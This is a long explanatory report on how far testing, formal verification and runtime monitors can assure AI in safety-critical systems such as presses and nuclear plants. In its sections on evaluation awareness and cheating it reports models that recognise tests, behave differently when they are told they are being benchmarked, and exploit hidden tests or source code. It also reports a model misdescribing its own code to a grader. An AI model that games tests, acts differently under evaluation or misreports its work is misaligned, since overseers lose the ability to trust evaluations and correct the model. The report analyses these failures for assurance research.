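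The evidence from a system that classifies skin conditions is weaker. For one of four skin types, accuracy varied between copies of the system more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). But when four groups are tested, at least one result that strong appears by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The researchers called these results exploratory.

Even if the press camera's developers retrain it on exactly the same pictures, the new version can match the old score and still respond differently to a kneeling worker. But some versions handle difficult conditions better without losing ordinary accuracy, so the developers can train several, test them all on kneeling workers and keep the best. This only helps with conditions they have thought of.

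### Shortcuts in the data

Sometimes training data reward the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks. Surgeons had drawn the marks around lesions they already thought were cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer in both the training and held-out test pictures. A network that ignored it would have scored worse. In use, the network would be given pictures of lesions that no surgeon had marked yet, so it could not rely on the ink.

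Retraining the model with a different random seed doesn't fix this, because using the ink marks improves training accuracy whatever the seed. Adding more pictures from the same clinics doesn't help either. The developers have to remove the marks or find pictures without them.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases from language and vision. One model answered yes to any question containing the words "Do you see a". Another labelled every sports picture as tennis. A third, meant to detect contradictions between sentences, reported one whenever the word "cat" appeared.

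The shortcut a network learns can depend on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent on the standard test, but some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about professions.

### Models that recognise tests

An image classifier processes a given picture the same way in a test as in use, but a general-purpose language model may respond differently if there are signs that it is being tested. This would matter for the control-room adviser if it were built on such a model, because engineers would test it on simulated reactor incidents, and some detail of the simulation could reveal that the incident was not real.

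Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers showed each model a transcript, asked it up to five questions about whether the exchange was a test, and turned the answers into a score. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

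These figures are rough. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also assumed the models answered honestly. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. Some of the apparent skill may be a response to writing style, because every model rated one Claude model's transcripts as most like real use.

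Other methods give similar results. In six models whose weights are public, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the network can separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered such internal signals and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

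OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen examined whether six models respected warnings they came across while working. They compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas the usual fear is that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

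The model's success seemed to depend most on what it took the test to be about. It succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when it took the warning for a malicious instruction that it was supposed to resist. The wrong guess may not have caused the failures, since warnings that look like attacks may be harder to handle anyway. The researchers also cautioned that they had matched test and real cases only approximately.

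A smaller experiment isolates the effect better because it changed only one sentence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. When an added opening line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it did so in 7 per cent. For the slightly older Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, the newer model is more sensitive than its predecessor to a cue that should have no bearing on the task.

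Making models larger and more capable has therefore had mixed effects. The larger image networks handled blur and pixelation better but still varied from copy to copy. Newer language models recognise tests more easily. None of the experiments described here shows that fragility disappears as models improve.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had a different difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates this by setting the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

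GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests for the final answer. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

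| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not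 change its conclusions.

A reliability test has the same weakness if testers can't agree on what counts as a failure. Suppose the control-room adviser gives the right recommendation in a simulated incident, but its reasoning shows that it read the answer from the simulator's files. The log records a success, but the engineers have learned nothing about how the adviser would perform in the plant. METR, too, could distinguish genuine successes from cheating only when it detected the cheating.

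### Whether a test needs a causal theory

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that these failures all arise because a test predicts future behaviour only if a causal theory connects the two, and nobody has such a theory of what a deep network does with its inputs. Crash tests and drug trials do rest on such theories. Regulators crash a car into a barrier at about 50 km/h. Because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower crash involves less deceleration, a car that protects its passengers at that speed should also protect them at lower speeds. In drug trials, researchers know from pharmacology that body weight affects how a dose acts, so they can expect future patients of similar weight to respond similarly.

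They illustrate this with a talking toy. A regulator tests whether the toy refuses dangerous requests, using a short list of requests in which every dangerous one happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses whenever it detects "help" gets full marks. If a child then asks for bomb-making instructions without saying "help", the toy answers. They conclude that nobody can know whether a test of such a model, however large, indicates its future behaviour.

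This claim is too strong in general. A pollster with a random sample of voters doesn't need a theory of why people vote as they do. Suppose the regulator drew 30,000 test requests at random from everything children will actually ask. A toy that relied on the word "help" would fail on that sample about as often as in use. If a toy made no mistakes on the sample, the formula for failure-free tests would give 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 requests, however it works internally.

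Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that developers keep modifying a model until it passes. If a worthless modification has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will pass. The danger is real, but a regulator can largely remove it by drawing a fresh sample each time. The ImageNet experiment is also evidence against repeated testing as a general explanation for failures outside tests. Developers had been comparing classifiers on the same pictures for years, yet the researchers traced the drop in accuracy to harder pictures rather than over-fitting.

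The argument is stronger when it concerns how test cases are chosen. The ImageNet researchers followed a known method to reproduce an existing collection and still ended up with harder pictures. A regulator has the more difficult task of choosing cases that represent future use. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that its models encounter far more situations than it can ever test, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports. A small sample can be enough, as it is in election polls, but test cases often differ in kind from actual use. Many safety tests put a single request to a model, while a user can lead it towards a harmful answer over a long conversation. Anthropic pointed out this gap in November, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

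A causal theory is most useful when test conditions differ from real ones. A crash engineer knows that speed matters and paint colour doesn't, and can tell whether a difference between the test and the road affects the result. Developers of neural networks have no comparable list of which factors matter. People learned only by trying that the retinal system was sensitive to the type of camera and the skin system to ink. Without a causal theory, developers can estimate a failure rate for the conditions they sampled, but they have little basis for applying that rate to other conditions.

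Stanovsky and colleagues accept that drugs also have side effects that nobody can explain, but they say scientists can then correct their theory, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. This overstates the contrast a little. Developers who have read about the ink marks can look for them in other collections, much as doctors watch for a known side effect. But knowing about ink marks does not let them predict the next shortcut. Stanovsky and colleagues would therefore require human approval wherever a malfunction could do grave harm.

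### Whether a test can show that something is absent

A second argument applies even to a perfectly representative test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive its users. A model that conceals a hidden objective throughout the test produces the same record as a model that has none, so an assessor can't tell from the record which of the two was tested.

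A clean record is evidence against a hidden objective only to the extent that a model with one is less likely to produce that record than a model without one. If a model can conceal its objective perfectly, a clean record should not change the assessor's opinion, however many cases the test has. But if the model gets through each case undetected 99 per cent of the time, its chance of getting through 1,000 independent cases is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence. The models that Li and colleagues tested were far from perfect at recognising tests, which suggests that behavioural tests still have some value. However, the cases are unlikely to be independent. If they all contain the same detail that gives them away as tests, a model that responds to that detail can get through all 1,000 as easily as one.

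Seth and Sankarapu limit their claim to properties of this kind. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough to show that a model has a certain capability, or to put bounds on bias or on robustness to specified changes. They also accept that stress tests in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, showed the value of giving outside testers more access, which helped them draw out what a model would do. But they argue that better ways of provoking bad behaviour still can't rule out bad behaviour that testers haven't found.

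One could object that aviation and medicine rely on probabilities and do not require proof that failures are absent. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers in those fields know the main ways their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the possible conditions. This is a fair description of aircraft wings but is less accurate for new drugs.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and tried to conceal misbehaviour. This somewhat reassured METR, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably also catch something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Something similar happened on a small scale with Fable 5.2, which appeared to cheat in almost none of peralice's test environments. Where the automatic grader did report cheating, the model's explanations were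 so convincing that peralice at first blamed the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

The argument matters much less for the press camera than for the control-room adviser. The camera's developers need to set an upper limit on how often it misses people, and they can test that if their pictures represent the factory. A general-purpose model that writes advice, uses other software and responds to signs of a test might also act differently in the plant than it did in testing.

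Seth and Sankarapu want to answer that question with evidence from inside the model. They cite an experiment in which a simple classifier, applied to a model's internal numbers, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question, and that a reproducible signal may not be the one that matters. Independent testers would also need access to the model's internal workings, which companies do not routinely give them.

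## What mathematical proof can add to testing

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody would think of trying. If engineers could prove that the press camera never misses a person, they would not need to run it for 30 million hours. The National Academies committee considered mathematical proof infeasible for large networks. Nobody has proved that a large image network does its whole job, but researchers can now prove narrower statements about networks with over a hundred million weights.

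In neural-network verification, an engineer chooses a region of inputs and a property that the output should have. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. It produces a proof or a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the property), or it runs out of time.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neuron in a network adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. This network has two inputs and two such neurons:

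y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the system is safe as long as y is at least 0.25. These ranges contain infinitely many inputs, so no set of tests can cover them all.

The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and is always positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second neuron receives x₁ + x₂ − 1, which lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so its output lies between 0 and 0.1. The smallest value of y that these ranges allow is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. This proves that y never falls below 0.2, which is not enough to show that it meets the requirement of 0.25.

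In fact no input gives 0.2. The first neuron outputs 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6, and the second outputs 0.1 only when x₁ is 0.8. For an exact answer, the verifier splits the problem according to whether the second neuron is off or on:

- If it is off, y = x₁ − x₂. The smallest value is 0.3, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3.
- If it is on, y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.3, y is at least 0.4.

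The true minimum is therefore 0.3, and the requirement holds. If the requirement had been 0.35, the point (0.6, 0.3) would have been a counterexample.

The first neuron needed no split because its input is positive throughout the region. Each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases.

Good verifiers avoid many splits by replacing an undecided ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. In this example, the line gives ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) ≤ 0.25(x₁ + x₂ − 0.7). Substituting this into the formula gives y ≥ 0.75x₁ − 1.25x₂ + 0.175. The smallest value of the right-hand side is 0.25, which is just enough to prove the requirement without splitting.

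### From collision avoidance to photographs

The best-known test case for neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network took five inputs describing the drone and a nearby aircraft, and its five outputs determined whether the drone should turn or stay on course. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, including that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier verifiers had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

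Splitting all 300 neurons into on and off cases could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex searches for a counterexample without first deciding which neurons are on. It uses a standard method for linear equations, repairs any values in its current guess that violate a ReLU, and splits a neuron into cases only when repairs don't resolve the search. In practice, it could ignore many of the neurons.

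Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created a set of test problems that illustrates the difficulty by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks for true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and the network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

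NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 verifiers that attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of these problems had originally taken days, and attempts at others had never finished.

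The table gives the winner's results on seven groups of problems.

| Networks | Inputs | Weights | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a small drone | 6 | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
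| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16 is much larger than anything Reluplex handled. In the previous year's competition, it was still in the secondary track, for problems that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). But size is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, yet the winner left more than a third of their problems undecided. Transformers use more complicated functions than ReLU, and the organisers had removed the easy problems from that group. Large language models are also transformers, with billions of weights. The competition's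 chatbot-safety problems involve only a small network with about 4,000 weights. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers for this network, and the proofs do not cover the language model.

For the traffic signs, the winner found 36 counterexamples and no proofs, although two of the three classifiers had scored above 95 per cent on ordinary German test pictures.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed verifier, and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They counted none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Rounding also causes errors, because many verifiers analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, while the computer that runs it rounds numbers. Rounding could invalidate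 a borderline result such as the small network's straight-line bound of exactly 0.25. In the long run, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proving stability instead of correctness

Engineers can state what ACAS Xu should do because its inputs are quantities such as speed and course. The press camera's input is a grid of pixel values, and the camera should report a person whenever the picture shows one. To prove that it always does, someone would first have to define which grids show a person. Nobody can write that definition, or the equivalent one for a pedestrian on a road. If engineers could, they might program it directly instead of using machine learning.

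In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues consider ultra-high reliability possible for conventional systems, which have specifications, but unlikely for learned models, which lack them. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, also gives the missing specification as a reason why hazard analysis of AI is very difficult and testing is limited.

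Researchers therefore usually prove stability around chosen inputs. They take a picture that a person has labelled, allow every pixel value to change by a small amount, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. In the vision-transformer problems, each value may change by one level out of 255. In another group of problems, for robots that recognise objects indoors, the camera may move about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn 0.00025 degrees.

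Such a proof helps against an attacker because it shows that no combination of tiny changes within the limit will fool the system. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as stickers on a stop sign.

Developers can train a network so that its stability is easier to prove, but this can make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include two networks of the same basic design, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One, trained to withstand changes of 2 levels out of 255, classified 84 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove that its classifications were both correct and stable for 66 per cent. For the other, trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

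Some researchers define more meaningful regions with a second network that generates pictures. In one group of problems, the generator produces a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verifier checks whether another network estimates that distance correctly for every scene the generator can produce within a small range of settings. The winner proved 8 of the 21 properties in this group and refuted 12. The developers of the press camera could do the same with a generator that produces pictures of workers standing, kneeling and bending. But the proof would cover only the generated workers, and someone would still have to show that real workers look like them to the camera.

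### A verified camera on an unsafe press

Suppose the specification requires the camera to be stable on 10,000 pictures of workers, even if every pixel value changes by up to 2 levels out of 255. If the verifier proves this for all 10,000, the camera passes verification, and the evidence for this requirement is stronger than any test could provide.

A fitter then kneels behind the press. His picture differs from each of the 10,000 by far more than two levels in thousands of pixels, so none of the proofs applies to it. The camera may miss him because it has learned to detect orange vests and he isn't wearing one. The proofs could not have revealed this, because changing pixels by two levels doesn't remove a vest from a picture. A network that reported a person in every picture would also have passed, though it would be useless.

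Even with a better camera, worn brakes can let the press hit someone whom the camera detected at two metres, as specified. A proof about the camera's weights cannot find this validation failure, because the weights contain no information about the brakes.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make the same point using the history of accidents, which can happen even when every component works as specified. They regard robustness to small input changes as necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. One example is an American model that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because less is spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how ill they were. A proof that it predicted costs accurately would not have helped, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

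They also describe how Boeing supported a new subsystem on the 737 MAX 8 by telling regulators that it had performed well on a military tanker. Boeing did not explain key differences on the MAX 8 to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Correct evidence about a component in one system may not apply in another.

### Tracing a requirement into the weights

A learned component has no line of code to which an assessor could trace the two-metre requirement. In conventional software, the assessor could find that line, and a comment there might give the stopping time that the programmer assumed.

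A very small network illustrates the difficulty. Katz and colleagues use one with a single input, two hidden neurons and an output that always equals the input, which can be written as

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

One neuron handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones, so neither copies the input by itself, and they produce the required behaviour only together. Doubling the weights going into each neuron and halving those coming out changes every weight but leaves the behaviour the same. A reader can work this out for two neurons, but nobody can for millions.

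The loss of traceability also weakens a standard check on testing. For conventional code, testers measure how many statements or branches their tests have run, and an untested branch indicates a behaviour they have missed. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons in the same way. Bensalem and colleagues object that, unlike a program variable, a neuron has no clear meaning, so the count may be unrelated to the property that matters. For example, the tests could activate every neuron in the camera's network without including a kneeling worker.

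A verifier can check a whole neural network against any property that engineers manage to write down, even if nobody knows what the network's weights mean. It can't recover a requirement that nobody wrote down, or show that the developers intended a particular behaviour.

### Controllers with few inputs

Proof is most useful when a network has only a few inputs, each representing a physical quantity. Engineers can then specify the correct output, and the proof can cover every state in which the system is meant to operate. The control-system certificates in the table are an example. In each problem, the task is to determine whether a network correctly identifies safe states throughout a bounded range. The states it classifies as safe must satisfy the safety limits, and a system that starts in one of those states must never leave the set. The winner proved this for 6 networks and found counterexamples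 for the other 6.

The counterexamples are valuable too, because each gives engineers an exact situation in which the prototype breaks a stated rule, one that random testing might take a very long time to find. About a quarter of the ACAS Xu problems produced a counterexample.

Proofs are also quicker to redo than tests after a system is retrained. Retraining invalidates both the old proofs and the failure-free hours recorded in testing, but a computer can repeat all 186 ACAS Xu checks in at most six hours.

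Engineers can sometimes prove part of a specification when they can't write all of it. Collins Aerospace, an American aircraft-equipment maker, contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. A network that breaks this rule is certainly wrong, even though the rule doesn't define the correct lifetime. The winner settled all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17.

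These proofs still depend on a model of the physical world. In the drone-stability problems, a small network approximates the drone's equations of motion, so the proof applies to the real drone only as far as the network matches how the drone actually moves. A proof about ACAS Xu assumes that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly. If a learned vision system estimated that position from camera images, the proof would not cover that system's errors.

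### The code around the model

A learned component needs conventional software to feed it data and act on its output, and engineers have proved properties of conventional software for decades. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical-device software, lists several cases. Developers proved the logic of the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro before writing it as code, and they report no faults since the line opened in 1998. Analysis of every possible run showed that the flight-control software on the Airbus A340 and A380 had no arithmetic or memory faults. The regulator accepted mathematical proof as evidence for the reactor shut-down software at the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario.

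Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells this kind of verification, and a list of successes doesn't show how often the approach fails. The paper does include one partial failure. Analysis found five timing faults in the control software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe before launch, but faults of the same kind later interrupted the mission. The paper also acknowledges that a proof is only as good as the requirements and model it rests on.

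For the press, engineers could prove that the surrounding code cuts the power whenever the camera reports a person, the pressure mat detects one, or no picture has arrived for a tenth of a second. The proof would not improve the camera's detection of people, but it can be written to hold whatever the network outputs. It would therefore remain valid after retraining, provided the surrounding code stays the same. This makes proof especially suitable for a runtime monitor, a simpler component that can override the AI.

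### Proof combined with statistics

Bensalem and colleagues argued in 2023 that existing methods could not provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. They proposed aiming for provable statistical guarantees, which put an upper limit on how often a system fails but do not rule out failure.

A proof can reduce the testing needed to show that a system meets a failure limit. Suppose a small controller must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testing alone requires about 30,000 failure-free demands for 95 per cent confidence. If a verifier has proved that the controller behaves correctly in a region that contains 99 per cent of real demands, any failures must come from the other 1 per cent. The controller meets the target if it fails less than once in 100 of those remaining demands, so about 300 failure-free tests drawn from them give the same confidence.

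Engineers must measure the controller's operational profile, meaning how it is used, before they can claim that the proof reduces the testing needed. If the proved region actually contains only 90 per cent of demands, the same 300 tests support a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, which is ten times worse than the target.

Some verifiers use statistics in the network check itself. NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 competition, can run a network on a sample of inputs and calculate a range that will contain its output with a chosen probability. This works on larger networks than exact proof does, but it again requires representative samples.

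For the press camera, combining proof with testing currently saves almost no testing. A new picture falls within a proved region only if every pixel is within two levels of the matching pixel in one of the 10,000 pictures, and a worker taking one step to the left changes the picture by more than that. The proved regions therefore contain practically none of the pictures the camera will take, so the 30 million hours of testing are still needed.

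## Restricting AI to roles where its failure is not hazardous

Engineers cannot yet show, by testing or proof, that the press camera has fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. They don't need to when the pressure mat is in place, because the workers' safety then depends on the mat, a simple device that they can assess by established methods. The camera is still useful because it can slow the press as people approach, which avoids some abrupt stops.

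*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) argues for restricting AI, wherever possible, to roles where its failure is not hazardous. Robin Bloomfield works at City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby at SRI International, an American research institute.

### Guarding the component or trusting it

Because testing alone cannot provide enough evidence, engineers who build critical systems get most of their confidence from understanding the design. Nobody understands a learned component this way, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust such components as little as they can. Safety should rest on guards, which check what the AI does and intervene when necessary. Guards are simpler than the AI and are built and assessed conventionally. Engineers already do something similar when they put off-the-shelf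 software of uncertain quality into a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, which holds that developers can make the learned component itself safe through careful training, built-in restrictions and extensive examination, and can count this work as evidence for the whole system. They object that people who take this second view often fail to assess realistically how much harm a failure could do, and therefore how much confidence they need. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), a short position paper, describes the choice as one between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". It recommends that governments encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk uses.

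The two views overlap in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards must use AI, and they describe a spectrum of how much designers rely on the learned component in the safety argument. Their case for relying on it very little is strongest when the target is one failure in a billion hours. For uses that need only modest confidence, they accept that statistically valid testing could be enough, but say the usual AI benchmarks do not qualify as such testing.

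### Failures that a plant can tolerate

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort nuclear uses of AI into four regions by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the AI has.

| | AI informs or assists a person's decision | AI decides, with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: for example, help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control and protection |
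| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: the most freedom to use AI | Region 2: less time for people to correct a fault |

Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether people can check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In region 4, a check may be technically possible but take too long. The control-room adviser could therefore belong in either region. Operators have time to check its suggested test schedule for next month, but they may not have time to check its recommendation of which valve to close during an emergency. The regulators do not claim that the chart measures risk.

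AI roles in the lower half of the chart can still affect safety. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system studies maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and identifies work that the plant could do less often. The AI has no connection to the reactor's safety systems, but if its advice leads to too little maintenance, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often, and some of these shutdowns will make the reactor shut down too.

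Suppose the reactor's protection system fails once in every 10,000 times the plant needs it. If the plant needs it once a year, the expected rate is one failure in 10,000 years. If the AI's advice raises shutdowns to three a year, that rate triples, even though the protection system is as reliable as before. The system is also no longer in the low-demand mode of IEC 61508, which covers functions needed at most once a year. Engineers who checked only whether the AI could interfere with the protection system would miss both effects.

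The regulators illustrate a tolerable failure with a glove box, a sealed container in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If an AI-controlled machine does the handling, the workers receive less radiation. The machine might damage the container, but the regulators say this risk may be negligible compared with the benefit. They advise designers to plan how to recover from a failure. If a worker has to open the container to free a jammed machine, the radiation received during that one repair could exceed the amount avoided over many days.

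In its 2026 report for ONR, Adelard distinguishes AI whose failure is harmless from AI whose failure is tolerable. A company can claim that no failure of the AI would cause a hazard, that other components or people would stop a failure from causing one, or that the AI might cause a hazard but prevents worse ones. For every claim, the company must also show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

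A company can most easily support the first claim when the AI has few possible outputs. If the AI sets a coolant valve between 40 and 60 per cent open, and a mechanical stop prevents any other position, engineers can check that the plant is safe throughout that range. They must also consider sequences of outputs. Adelard warns that a learned controller may react strongly to noise in its inputs and cause oscillations. The valve might then swing between 40 and 60 per cent all day, and checking each position separately would not cover this.

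Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe if the same stop limited its outputs. This limit shows that the risk is tolerable, but the company still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller.

Even an AI that only supplies information can contribute to an accident. An AI searching old records may leave out the only report of a cracked pipe, and Adelard notes that people find omissions much harder to spot than wrong statements. The user needs other sources, and enough time and experience to compare them.

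### How a runtime monitor works

When an AI's failure could cause harm, engineers can add a runtime monitor that checks its output and can override it. A common version is the Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, trace to work published in 2001. A capable but unverified controller runs the system, and the monitor switches to a verified one when the system approaches the edge of its safe range. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the same arrangement for a neural network, with a backup that is less capable but much better assured.

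For example, a chemical vessel may become dangerous above 100°C, while an AI controls the flow of coolant to keep the reaction as productive as possible.

1. The monitor reads the temperature from its own sensor. If it shared the AI's sensor, one fault could mislead both.
2. It compares the reading with a switching limit. If the temperature can rise by at most 2°C a second and the backup needs five seconds to take effect, the limit can be no higher than 90°C.
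3. Below the limit, the monitor passes the AI's commands to the coolant valve.
4. At the limit, it disconnects the AI and gives the valve to a conventional controller, which opens it fully.
5. The AI stays disconnected until the operators have found out what happened.

None of these steps depends on how the AI chooses its commands. The safety case depends on the sensor, the switch, the backup controller and the figure of 2°C a second, all of which engineers can examine with existing methods. If the figure is wrong, the monitor will act too late even if it works correctly.

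A monitor also needs something safe to do when it takes over. The vessel can cool down and a train can stop, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Adelard doubts that a conventional backup will be available for most AI tasks, since a company with a conventional system that could do the job would probably use it instead of AI. Without a backup, the monitor would have to hand control to a person.

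The vessel's monitor watches what the AI does. Adelard calls this a behaviour monitor and describes two other types. An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the range the developers designed the AI for, such as whether the factory is bright enough for the camera. A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the AI, such as low confidence in an answer. Adelard is wary of health monitors because they usually depend on the AI's internal values, and it says nobody should treat a confidence score as a probability or use it to calculate reliability. Grosvenor and colleagues cite earlier research in which such scores became less accurate on unfamiliar data, where a monitor would most depend on them.

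### Errors that the monitor cannot see

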